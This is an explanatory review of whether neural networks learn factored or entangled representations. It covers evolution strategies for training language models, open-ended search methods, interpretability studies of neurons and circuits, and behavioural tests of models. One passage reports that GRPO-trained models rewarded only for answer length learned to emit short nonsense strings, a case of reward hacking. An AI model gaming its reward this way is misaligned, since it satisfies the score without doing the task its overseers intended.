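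Compression is unlikely to supply these controls when the training data is one still picture. Picbreeder's users, by contrast, could pick variants that changed in interesting ways, and so give the search information about how a face can vary. If open-ended search has an advantage that a regulariser can't replace, it is probably this information. A large and varied set of skulls might give gradient descent the same information.

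## Can evolutionary and open-ended methods train large networks?

Picbreeder's networks were tiny, and a visitor could judge each one's picture at a glance. A large language model has billions of weights. Evolutionary methods can help such a model only if they can search that many weights with a practical amount of computation.

### One number per trial

Running a network forwards on some data gives its error. A single backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass, then gives the slope of the error with respect to each weight. An evolutionary algorithm only runs networks forwards, and each trial of a randomly changed network gives a single score, however many weights changed.

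Suppose the score rises or falls in a straight line around the current weights, with a gradient g that has d components, one per weight. Pick a random vector ε whose components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Score the network once with a small multiple of ε added to its weights and once with the same multiple subtracted. The difference between the scores gives the slope along ε, which is ε·g, and multiplying this by ε gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

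ĝ = (ε·g)ε

The estimate is right on average, but each one lies along its own random direction, and with many weights a random direction is almost at right angles to g. For an average over N directions, Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give the expected squared error as

(d + 1)/N × ‖g‖²

The number of trials therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of weights. For the dense skull network with 5,477 weights, the error is at least as large as the gradient until the number of trials reaches 5,478. A model with four billion weights needs about four billion trials to bring the error down to the size of the gradient, while gradient descent still needs only one backward pass.

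### Directions that don't matter

This formula counts errors in all directions equally, even though many directions may have no effect on the score. Suppose the score depends on only r directions in weight space and is flat along the others. Within the directions that matter, the expected squared error is only

(r + 1)/N × ‖g‖²

and d has dropped out. If r were 29, a population of 30 random directions would give an error about as large as the gradient, and much of it would average out over many steps. The remaining noise would move the weights without changing the score.

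Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, suggest that something like this explains their results. They adjusted billions of weights with a population of 30, whereas earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. Their models had already learned language through gradient descent, and adapting such a model to one task may require changes in relatively few directions. A network with random weights hasn't learned anything yet, so there is less reason to expect a small r.

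### Climbing a smoothed score

Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy, which, as described earlier, averages random changes to a network, weighting each change by the score of the changed copy. For example, a network with a single weight might have two changed copies. One has a random change of ε = 1 and a score of 0.6, and the other has ε = −1 and a score of 0.4. The weighted changes add up to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the weight increases.

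Each copy has weights w + σε, where σ sets the size of the changes. The copies form a cloud around w, and the update estimates how the cloud's average score, J(w), changes when the cloud moves. A small move makes points on the leading side more likely and points on the trailing side less likely. For a cloud with the standard bell shape, the relative change in likelihood is proportional to ε/σ, which gives

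∇J(w) = (1/σ) × the average of F(w + σε) ε

This formula uses the score F but not its slope, so it works even if the score has sudden jumps. Suppose an answer scores 0 if a weight w is negative and 1 if it is positive. The slope is zero on both sides, so gradient descent doesn't change the weight. But with w = −1 and σ = 1, the weight is positive in about 16% of the copies. Those copies score 1, and on average they raise w.

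Lehman and colleagues pointed out that averaging also makes the search favour weights that tolerate random changes. They tried an evolution strategy on a landscape with a ring of high scores around a hole where the score was zero. When the random changes were large, the centre of the cloud of copies settled in the hole, because many copies landed on the ring. They also trained networks with about 167,000 weights to control a simulated walking humanoid. The networks trained by the evolution strategy tolerated random changes to their weights much better than networks that walked equally well but were trained by a genetic algorithm or a gradient-based method.

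This tolerance is close to what weight sweeps test, but a network can have it without having weights that change the output in useful ways. If an evolution strategy had to match a fixed picture of a skull, a winking skull would score no better than one with the same number of wrong pixels scattered over its face.

In large networks, even the preference for tolerant weights may fade. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that evolution strategies become equivalent to an ordinary numerical estimate of the slope as the number of weights grows. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves more precisely that the average update approaches the plain gradient if σ, the typical size of the random change to each weight, shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights d grows. The random change as a whole has a length of about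 σ√d, so under this condition its length shrinks toward zero.

Kaya and Hashemi compared the direction of the update with the true gradient in a language model with 0.6 billion weights. When they changed blocks of 256 weights, the average over 8,192 random directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the gradient, where 1 means the same direction. But changing all the weights with the same σ would make each random change about 1,500 times longer, so smoothing could still matter there.

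### Results on language models

Evolution strategies also need a lot of memory, because every copy of the network needs its own random change to every weight. Sarkar and colleagues introduced EGGROLL, which builds the change to each weight matrix by multiplying every number in one short random list by every number in another. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of almost 17 million. EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster when models had billions of weights and populations were large. According to Kaya and Hashemi, the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the squared error for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

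Qiu and colleagues trained seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They compared the evolution strategy with PPO and GRPO, two forms of reinforcement learning that use gradients to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) repeated the comparison with GRPO on a newer model and more tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the best gradient-based result where there were several.

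| Model and task | Before | Evolution strategy | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights, Countdown (Qiu and colleagues) | 0.1 | 14.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion, Countdown (Qiu and colleagues) | 31.2 | 66.8 | 55.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion, Countdown (Qiu and colleagues) | 8.1 | 61.2 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, Countdown (Hoy and colleagues) | 20.5 | 78.6 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, chemistry (Hoy and colleagues) | 63.4 | 76.5 | 74.9 |
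| RWKV-7, 14 billion, AIME 2024 mathematics (Sarkar and colleagues) | 13 | 30 | – |

The last row has no gradient-based result because GRPO needed too much memory for that model. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, both methods ran on the same hardware for the same time. EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown, and GRPO reached 23%.

Smoothing may also protect against some shortcuts. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded models only for the length of their answers, those trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols, but those trained with the evolution strategy did not. The researchers suggest this is because a trick that works only at very precise weights scores poorly on average across the copies.

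Reinforcement learning suits evolution relatively well. The reward usually comes only after a complete answer, so GRPO also has to estimate its gradient from noisy samples. When a language model first learns to predict text, the exact gradient can be computed from its error on every word, so evolution loses much more information by not using it.

Sarkar and colleagues trained one language model from scratch, a small recurrent network that predicts text character by character. All its weights are 8-bit integers, which ordinary gradient descent can't adjust in small steps. Its best error on new text was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by SGD. Because the architectures also differ, the gap may not come from the training method alone. The largest population had 1,048,576 members and used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer.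 A population of 2 did much worse than larger ones.

### What changed inside the models

None of these studies appears to test whether evolution strategies produce better-factored representations. Hoy and colleagues come closest, because they compare how an evolution strategy and GRPO changed the weights of the 4-billion-parameter model. Training on Countdown with the evolution strategy moved the weights a distance of 87.28, compared with 1.00 for GRPO. The two changes were almost at right angles to each other. GRPO left 88% of the weights practically unchanged, while the evolution strategy left less than 4% that way.

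Nearly all of the longer movement was noise. At each step, an evolution strategy with N copies and a step size of α adds random changes with a variance of about α²/N to every weight, including those that don't affect the task. After T steps, the expected squared distance is

α²Td/N

With α = 0.00075, 100 steps, four billion weights and a population of 30, the squared distance is 7,500, so the distance is about 87. Models on the straight line between the two solutions performed about as well as the solutions themselves, so the methods hadn't found separate peaks.

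These measurements concern weights, and a large change in weights doesn't have to change how a network organises its representations. A random walk among equally good solutions could in principle reach a factored one, but if Do and colleagues are right that factored solutions are rare, the walk is more likely to leave a factored solution than to find one.

The walk also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8% after the model had learned four tasks in turn with the evolution strategy. With GRPO, accuracy rose to 78.3%. Directions that were flat for the new tasks evidently mattered for other abilities.

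On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt suggested examining large networks that other people had trained by evolution, and pointed out that this would first require a measure of how tangled they are. It would be easier to start with the skull. An evolution strategy could train the dense network's 5,477 weights with a few thousand trials per step, and researchers could print the hidden neurons as before. If the result were as tangled as the one from gradient descent, then replacing gradient descent with random changes to the weights would not be enough to untangle the network, at least when the architecture and target are fixed.

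### Evolving prompts and programs

Many recent systems that combine evolution with language models don't evolve the models' weights. Some mutate the wording of a prompt and keep the versions that get the best answers. Others use a language model to rewrite computer programs and keep the ones that score best on a test. Similarly, when Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with AI users, evolution changed the small networks that drew the pictures, while the vision-language models stayed fixed.

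A better prompt may improve a model's answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights. If the weights encode one way of counting bricks and another of counting apples, both remain. Evolving programs could help indirectly, by discovering a new training method that produces factored networks. Model merging uses evolution to search for good ways to combine the weights of existing models. This does produce new weights, but from ones that gradient descent has already shaped.

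### Archives instead of a single goal

An evolution strategy that maximises a fixed score has the same kind of target as ordinary training. Open-ended methods change what the search rewards.

Lehman and Stanley's novelty search rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. The score is typically the average distance between its behaviour and the most similar behaviours found so far. For a robot in a maze, the behaviour might be the place where it stops. A robot that reaches a new corner gets a high score even if that corner is far from the exit. The original experiments evolved the robots' networks with NEAT, without gradient descent. Stanley says novelty search also led to more compact networks. Compactness is weak evidence of factoring, because a small network can still mix the controls for different features.

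MAP-Elites, by Mouret and Clune, stores the best solution it finds of each kind. A researcher chooses some features, such as the symmetry and brightness of a picture, and divides their values into a grid. The algorithm repeatedly picks a stored solution, mutates it and works out which cell the offspring belongs in. If that cell is empty or holds a worse solution, the algorithm stores the offspring there. The solutions can be network weights, and the basic algorithm uses no gradients.

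A picture in one cell can therefore become the ancestor of a very different one, much as an egg led to a teapot in Picbreeder. Kumar and colleagues recommend MAP-Elites as a model for this reason. According to Earle and colleagues, earlier work found that methods like MAP-Elites helped evolution reproduce known Picbreeder images, while evolution towards a single target failed. That result doesn't show how the networks that produced the images were organised.

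### Inventing tasks along with solutions

POET, by Wang and colleagues, evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated walkers that have to cross them. It creates new courses by mutating old ones and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. A walker that has learned on one course can move to another and replace the walker there. In the original version, an evolution strategy trained each walker, but gradient-based reinforcement learning could train them too.

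OMNI, by Zhang and colleagues, is a hybrid method in which an open-ended process chooses tasks and an agent learns them through gradient-based reinforcement learning. It uses a language model to select interesting tasks, because a computer can generate endless tasks that are learnable but pointless, such as slight variations on one already mastered. A later version also uses the language model to write new tasks as code.

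POET and OMNI both show that a system can keep producing new goals, but neither appears to have given direct evidence of factored representations. Kumar and colleagues see them as possible inspiration, but say there is no definitive way yet to combine such a process with SGD for large models.

### Gradient descent with a moving goal

The main attraction of a hybrid is that it could improve the order in which a network learns. Kumar and colleagues doubt that anyone could work out by hand the best order for learning everything on the internet, such as whether a model should learn about toasters before ovens. People partly avoid this problem by ignoring what they aren't ready to learn. A child learning to count, for example, usually tunes out calculus because it is incomprehensible. A process like OMNI's, which selects tasks the agent can currently learn, could do something similar for a network.

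But a good order of tasks may not be enough. Gradient descent on a new task can overwrite what the network learned from the last one, and it may build a new mechanism instead of reusing an existing one. The tasks would also have to share parts that the network keeps from one task to the next.

Gradient descent could also pursue novelty directly. A CPPN's picture depends smoothly on its weights, so training could increase the distance between that picture and the ones already in an archive. A suitable distance measure is hard to choose. In a 100-pixel black-and-white picture of a skull, a wink might change 5 pixels, while a negative changes all 100. Counting changed pixels would favour negatives and noise over winks. A distance computed by an image-recognition model might better match what people find interesting, but gradient descent is good at finding meaningless patterns that such models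 misclassify.

A large model's novelty would also be harder to judge than a CPPN's. One picture shows everything a CPPN does, so Picbreeder's visitors saw each network's full behaviour when they chose between them. Someone comparing two versions of a language model sees only a sample of each version's answers, and would have to select from many versions over many generations.

Stanley is nevertheless optimistic. On the show he listed several features of Picbreeder that might matter, including evolution itself, the lack of a final objective and the gradual growth of the networks. He also mentioned regularisation, and thought these might all be instances of a more general principle that works without any of Picbreeder's particular features. He would rather find a method that learns an orderly representation from the start than rely on grokking to clean up a tangled one, since doing so could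 take a lot of compute in a large model.

He expects several routes because natural evolution produced the human brain, which he guesses is better factored than a language model. If only one obscure algorithm could produce such representations, evolution would have needed extraordinary luck to find it. This argument depends on his guess about the brain. Natural evolution, like Picbreeder, had no final goal and built on earlier forms over many generations, so its success is better evidence for open-ended evolution than for a version of gradient descent that imitates it.

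## Are large models entangled inside?

Stanley's guess that a language model is worse factored than a brain is hard to check, because nobody can plot the full activity of a large model's neurons. Researchers instead analyze a single ability, or sample neurons and try to work out what each one does. Work on single abilities has mostly found collections of special-purpose rules, while recent work on neurons reports considerable order.

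### An Othello player built from local rules

In the board game Othello, a new disc flips every straight line of opposing discs that it traps between itself and another disc of its own colour. The same rule applies to all 64 squares and all eight directions.

In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal Othello moves from earlier moves, and found that its activity encoded the state of the board. Later analysis showed that this code is simpler than it first looked. The network marks each square as "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player about to move, and weighted sums of its activity recover these marks almost perfectly. The network can therefore reuse one set of rules for flipping pieces, whereas a code based on black and white would need a separate set for each colour.

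The way the network updates the board is less tidy. In 2024, researchers who analyzed an eight-layer version found many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board. Kumar and colleagues cite one that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains one compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only the local rules.

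A network like this is fractured by definition, because it stores one regularity many times. Whether gradient descent caused this depends on whether the architecture allows anything much better. A transformer applies the same weights to every move in the list, but not to every square of the board. After each move it has to update many squares in a single pass, and it can't slide one set of weights along row 4 and reuse it on row 5. Separate neurons for separate places may be close to the best it can do. Clune and colleagues' evolved networks had the same problem when they needed one detector for each half of an eight-pixel image. The skull comparison is stronger evidence about gradient descent, because the evolved weights prove that the architecture could hold a factored solution.

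### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic in language models looks similar. According to Kumar and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues found in 2024 that models often calculate with a collection of heuristics, many of which apply only within a certain range. For example, one rule might favour answers between 150 and 180 when both inputs lie within certain limits. Enough overlapping rules can single out the right answer even though none of them adds the inputs.

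In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. Kumar and colleagues mention one part of the process, a rule of thumb that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92. A parallel path uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. If the rough estimate covers 88 to 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

These two paths look more like a division of labour than fracture, because one encodes the answer's approximate size and the other its last digit. Both are needed, since the estimate alone would leave ten candidates and the last digit alone would allow 5, 15, 25 and so on. Separate rules for adding numbers in different ranges are a better candidate for fracture, because they all do the same job.

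A more telling test is whether the model uses the same paths wherever it has to add. Lindsey and colleagues found some reuse of this kind: the part that adds a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model predicted a journal article's year from its volume number, which requires addition that isn't written out. At least for this piece of the calculation, the model doesn't use separate methods for different contexts, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples.

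### Are neurons already clean?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled neurons, some of which he helped produce. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network packs unrelated features into too few neurons.

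Much of the early work used InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition had made the original neurons hard to interpret, neurons in the small networks should have mixed unrelated things.

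He also re-examined a circuit that he and Chris Olah had found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from that combination, but he now reports that none do. Following neurons through training gave him another explanation for why some respond to odd mixtures of features. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its responses look unrelated at the end of training because each developed from the one before.

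For language models, the essay's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The 90% and 1.7% figures come from different models, tools and standards, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much less entangled networks have become.

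The 90% figure also depends on judgement. When a neuron for the *Titanic* is only weakly active, the text may be about sea voyages in general or steam engines, and someone has to decide whether the neuron has one job or three. Cammarata says the share changes with this choice and with how weak an activation is counted, and warns against treating it as precise.

Other groups have reached compatible conclusions by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.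 One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks entangled if judged only by the texts that activate it, but it contributes the same name to the output in both cases.

But examining neurons one at a time can miss features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that weren't apparent in any single neuron. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the new techniques work on models whose architecture isn't public.

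### How many neurons does each word need?

Measuring sparsity takes less judgement than counting jobs. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured it in a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token (a word or part of a word), they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron studied. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

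inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models, by between 1.4 and roughly 6 times. The post doesn't test Cammarata's 90%, which inneratom-ai plans to do next.

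Neither the share nor the number of neurons needed per token shows whether a model is fractured. If someone copied every neuron in a network and halved the outgoing weights, each pair would have the same effect as the original neuron. The share needed would stay the same, but the number would double. A rising number could therefore mean that large models duplicate more, or equally that they draw finer distinctions, as the neurons for particular kinds of car suggest.

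### A readable neuron can still be a duplicate

A neuron that shows only the skull's left eye is easy to understand, even if another neuron duplicates the shape for the right eye. Curve detectors are a real example. Each responds to a curve at a particular orientation, which makes it easy to understand, but together they store much the same shape many times.

Evidence that each neuron has one function therefore bears on the factored half of UFR, but hardly on the unified half. It is incomplete even for the factored half, because a neuron with one clear function can still have side effects on other neurons that should be independent of it.

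Shone and Dunlap's results on facts show how one half can occur without the other. Making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, and the model recalls the fact through several paths, each interpretable. These paths may hold copies of the same knowledge, or they may supply different evidence for one answer, as the estimate of the sum and its last digit do in addition. One could test this by correcting the fact along one path and checking whether the others still produce the old answer.

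Sheppard and colleagues make a similar reply to Cammarata, arguing that even if networks are easier to understand than people thought, interpretability research mostly describes representations and doesn't evaluate how good they are. But Cammarata's essay weakens one of Kumar and colleagues' supporting arguments. They suggested that FER might explain why large models are so hard to interpret, and there is less to explain if most neurons turn out to be readable.

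### Replacing a model's activity with a formula

A stronger test of order is to write down a factored code and see whether a model can run on it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They describe an input as a set of fillers, such as words, each of which occupies a role, such as subject or object. Every filler i has a list of numbers fᵢ, and its role has a list rᵢ. The tensor product fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ multiplies each number in one list by each number in the other. The code for the whole input is

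W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where the matrix W and the constants b fit the sum to the size and shape of the model's own activity.

For example, "cats chase dogs" can be encoded without its verb, using (1, 2) for cats, (3, 1) for dogs, (1, 0) for subject and (0, 1) for object. Before W and b are applied, the products add up to (1, 2, 3, 1) for this sentence and (3, 1, 1, 2) for "dogs chase cats". Adding only the lists for the two words would give (4, 3) for both sentences.

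A code like this is factored because it describes the word and its position separately, and uses the same description of a word in every position. It also needs fewer lists of numbers than a code with a separate entry for every noun in every position. In one experiment, the inputs were sequences drawn from 300 nouns, with 12 possible positions. The formula needs 312 lists of numbers, plus W and b, whereas separate entries would take 3,600.

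McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to the activity of GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. They then replaced the model's activity for each input with the formula's output, at every layer, and let the model answer. Its accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points. They could also change the model's interpretation of a sentence by editing the activity. For example, after they subtracted the code for "polite" as a description of the object and added the code for "polite" as a description of the subject, the model treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as intended 90.3% of the time.

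The formula could still have fit a model that coded every pair of word and position separately. To check, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out of the fitting and then tested the formula on them. If a model coded each pair separately, the other pairs would give no information about the missing ones. With three missing pairs, the best strategy would be to assign the three leftover words to the three empty places at random, which succeeds one time in six. The formula did clearly better than this baseline in nearly every model they tested. Among GPT-OSS's six tasks, the exception was arithmetic, which also had the largest drop in accuracy. This could be because the model still adds with rules for particular ranges, though noise in the fit could have the same effect.

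This is the best evidence so far that large models trained by gradient descent contain factored representations. It is weaker evidence that these representations are unified, because McCoy and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each task. The model might have one code for "subject" when it turns a sentence into the passive and another when it changes the tense. One could test this by fitting the formula on one task and using its codes to edit the model's activity on the other.

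The formula also describes only the finished activity. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a complete feather without explaining how feathers grow. Their example of why the difference matters is word2vec, a table with a separate list of numbers for each word and nothing linking the lists. In that table, king − man + woman comes out close to queen, as if the lists shared parts for royalty and sex. But if "queen" had been missing from the training text, its numbers would not have ended up in the right place.

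In this respect, word2vec is like the network that stores the skull's two eyes separately. A representation can therefore be perfectly regular and still be fractured underneath. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks often fail on new combinations of familiar parts even though their representations look compositional.

### Maps, circles and shared geometry

Other studies have found orderly shapes in the activity of language models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) recounts that Gurnee and Tegmark showed in 2023 that models encode places and dates linearly, so weighted sums of a model's activity give a location on a map or a point in time. Engels and colleagues found that models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a Claude model represents the number of characters in a line of text as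 a position along a smooth curve, and uses it to determine when to start a new line.

These shapes are compact and suit what they represent, since December is next to January on a circle but far from it on a line. They show that gradient descent doesn't just store an unrelated fact for each month. But finding one circle doesn't rule out a second elsewhere in the model, or show whether every task involving months uses the same one.

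Another argument for order inside large models is that different models come to resemble each other. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on large and varied data converge on the same representation, which they called platonic. The intuition, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, is that only one geometry fits a dense enough sample of reality.

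Similarity between models is poor evidence of factoring, however. Common similarity measures compare the distances between inputs in one model with the distances between the same inputs in another. A rotation leaves these distances unchanged, so the tidy code for the skull's eyes and mouth would count as identical to its rotated version. Copying every neuron multiplies the distances by the same amount, so the measures would not detect duplication either. Two models could also match perfectly because both had learned the same fractured code.

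The agreement is also partial. Mineault points out that some of these measures mostly reflect the directions in which activity varies most. Models can share a small set of these directions and still have many others of their own, along which activity varies little. In vision networks, some of these other directions can't be predicted from brain activity, and one interpretation is that they are brittle features that don't help a network generalise.

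### Do more data and more tasks force sharing?

Kumar and colleagues say the biggest hope for large models is that more data will unify their representations without any special method. One reason to expect this is that every additional task rules out some of the solutions that worked for the earlier ones. Suppose a network has to report e + m for a face with eyes of size e and a mouth of width m. It can discard the difference between e and m without making any errors. If it also has to report e − m, its last hidden layer must contain enough information to recover both e and m, since half the sum of the two answers is e and half their difference is m.

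Experiments with small networks support this. In 2023 Johnston and Fusi trained networks on several classification tasks that depended on the same underlying variables. With enough tasks, the networks represented the variables so that a simple readout could separate them and generalize to new cases. Driscoll and colleagues reported in 2024 that a recurrent network trained on many tasks reused the same pieces of computation, such as a way to hold an angle in memory, in the tasks that required them. That result concerns the unified half of UFR, which most of the evidence from language models does not settle.

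Limited capacity is another reason to share. In 2025 Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-style transformers can store about 3.6 bits per weight. Their models memorised training text until they reached that capacity, then memorised less and began to generalise. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the text such models learn from, so it has to find regularities.

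This pressure is much weaker for small skills, though. Suppose a mechanism for addition takes 100,000 weights. Ten copies would take a million, or about 0.01% of the model. Removing nine of them would free almost no room, so a model can be full and still have several ways to add. Larger models have even more room for spare copies.

The Othello network also shows that a lot of data isn't always enough. Kumar and colleagues describe its training set as massive, yet the network appears to have learned local rules. But the data all came from one task with one set of legal moves, so this is evidence about the quantity of data more than its variety.

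Kumar and colleagues' main reply is that models will be slowest to develop shared mechanisms in the areas where sharing matters most. Even if plentiful examples unify a model's arithmetic, there will always be little data on new scientific hypotheses, new algorithms or new kinds of art, so they expect representations there to stay fractured. This is plausible, but a model that sees only a few examples of a topic may not have enough to build a separate mechanism for it, and may use a general one it learned elsewhere. Scarce data would then lead to a poor connection to the general mechanism rather than a duplicate of it. Nobody seems to have compared how often each happens, for instance by teaching a model to count a rare kind of object and checking which neurons it uses.

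### One network, many skulls

Kumar and colleagues proposed training a single network to draw more and more skulls, which would let researchers examine variety and capacity in a setting where they can see every neuron. No one appears to have published an attempt at this test.

The closest evidence comes from image generators trained on many pictures. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that moving such a model's input in certain directions often changes the picture in surprisingly interpretable ways. Nobody bred these models, so varied data can evidently give gradient descent some of the controls that training on a single skull image couldn't. Kumar and colleagues object that these models still take on the biases of their training data, and that varying an input differs from varying the weights. A generator could respond smoothly to an input that controls the width of the mouth and still compute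 the left and right corners separately.

To test this in the many-skulls experiment, researchers could wait until the network had learned its skulls, train it briefly on only the left half of a new one, and check what it drew on the right. A network that stores the halves together should produce a matching right half, as network B did when it learned |x| from positive inputs alone. We would not expect this from a fractured network. Repeating the test on a network trained on as many unrelated pictures would show whether any improvement came from what the skulls have in common or just from training on more pictures.

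The size of the network would matter too. If the dense skull network's 5,477 weights could also hold about 3.6 bits each, they would hold roughly 20,000 bits, which is 2,500 bits per skull for eight skulls but only about 300 per skull for 64. Repeating the experiment with wider networks would show whether varied data are enough to unify a representation, or whether the network must also run out of room for duplicates.

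## Do entangled representations limit what a network can do?

The trained skull network draws its one picture perfectly, so its entangled representation does no harm unless someone wants a different picture. Kumar and colleagues expect such representations to do harm when a network has to go beyond its training data. They predict poor generalisation where data are sparse, poor creativity, and inefficient continual learning (learning new things one after another without losing the old ones).

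### Three predicted weaknesses

A network with few examples of a topic has to apply principles that it learned elsewhere. If it stores a principle as several narrow rules, those rules may not cover the new case. If the rules are also entangled, using one may disturb something unrelated. Kumar and colleagues expect these problems to matter most at the edge of human knowledge, and to look like clumsiness with unfamiliar material.

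Creating something new usually means changing some regularities of a familiar thing and keeping the rest. The iPhone, for example, extended and combined what people already knew about computers and phones. A butterfly with one small wing loses the symmetry in wing size, but it still looks plausible if the small wing has a compressed version of the large wing's pattern. A network that stores each wing separately can't easily shrink the pattern along with the wing.

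Fracture and entanglement both hinder continual learning. In a fractured network, improvements in arithmetic learned for calculus don't carry over to physics. Entanglement means that training one feature can also change another. Suppose a network computes the size of a skull's eyes as p and the width of its mouth as p + q. If it is trained only to widen the mouth by 1, gradient descent raises p and q by 0.5 each, so the eyes also grow by 0.5. If the mouth's width were just q, the eyes would stay the same.

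However, fracture can also protect old knowledge. If a network uses separate arithmetic for calculus and physics, bad training in one can't damage the other, whereas in a unified network mistakes spread as easily as improvements. Unification should therefore make learning more efficient, but it prevents forgetting only if what the network newly learns is correct everywhere the network applies it.

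### Pencils, chickens and thumbs

The first behavioural evidence comes from GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that is now outdated. Kumar and colleagues told it that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and asked how many things they had. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When they changed the objects to 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it was wrong in all three trials, and the answer printed in the paper was 10. The numbers are the same, so the difference must come from the objects or the words for them.

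GPT-4 gets such questions right with every kind of object. It may have one general method of adding, or it may have kept a separate method for animals and corrected it after seeing more examples, and either would give the same answers. Kumar and colleagues accept that a fix doesn't show which of these happened, though later in the paper they write that GPT-4 seems to have unified its addition.

A wrong answer doesn't settle whether GPT-3 had separate methods of adding for different objects either. It might have had a single sound method but failed to use it when the question mentioned chickens. One could test for a shared method by training a model to add differently, say in base 9, using only questions about pencils. If its answers about chickens changed in the same way, it probably uses the same mechanism for both.

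In spring 2025, Kumar and colleagues found similar contrasts in GPT-4o. It could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed in all three trials to do the same with the words of "I am coming for tomorrow that way". It could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's hand with one. There appears to be no published retest of these two examples on current models.

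Neither pair is as well matched as the pencils and chickens. Replacing "I" with "you" makes "am" ungrammatical, and GPT-4o changed that word too, although the instructions forbade it. Kumar and colleagues see this as entanglement between grammar and following instructions. But the word task is also harder than the number task, because a list of numbers has no grammar to preserve. A model has probably seen many more pictures of human hands, including some with extra thumbs, than of apes' hands. It could draw both with one method that works poorly on apes.

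### Rewording a request

Later tests cover many more prompts. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, started with 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a request for a blog post of at least 400 words. They wrote nine variants of each prompt. GPT-5 succeeded on 95.9% of the originals, but it succeeded on both the original and all nine variants for only 78.4% of them, a relative drop of 18.3%.

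Sheppard and colleagues cite this drop as evidence of FER and describe the changes as non-semantic. But only three of the nine variants are pure rewordings. Three others add a compatible instruction, and the last three change the request, for example by asking for around 450 words.

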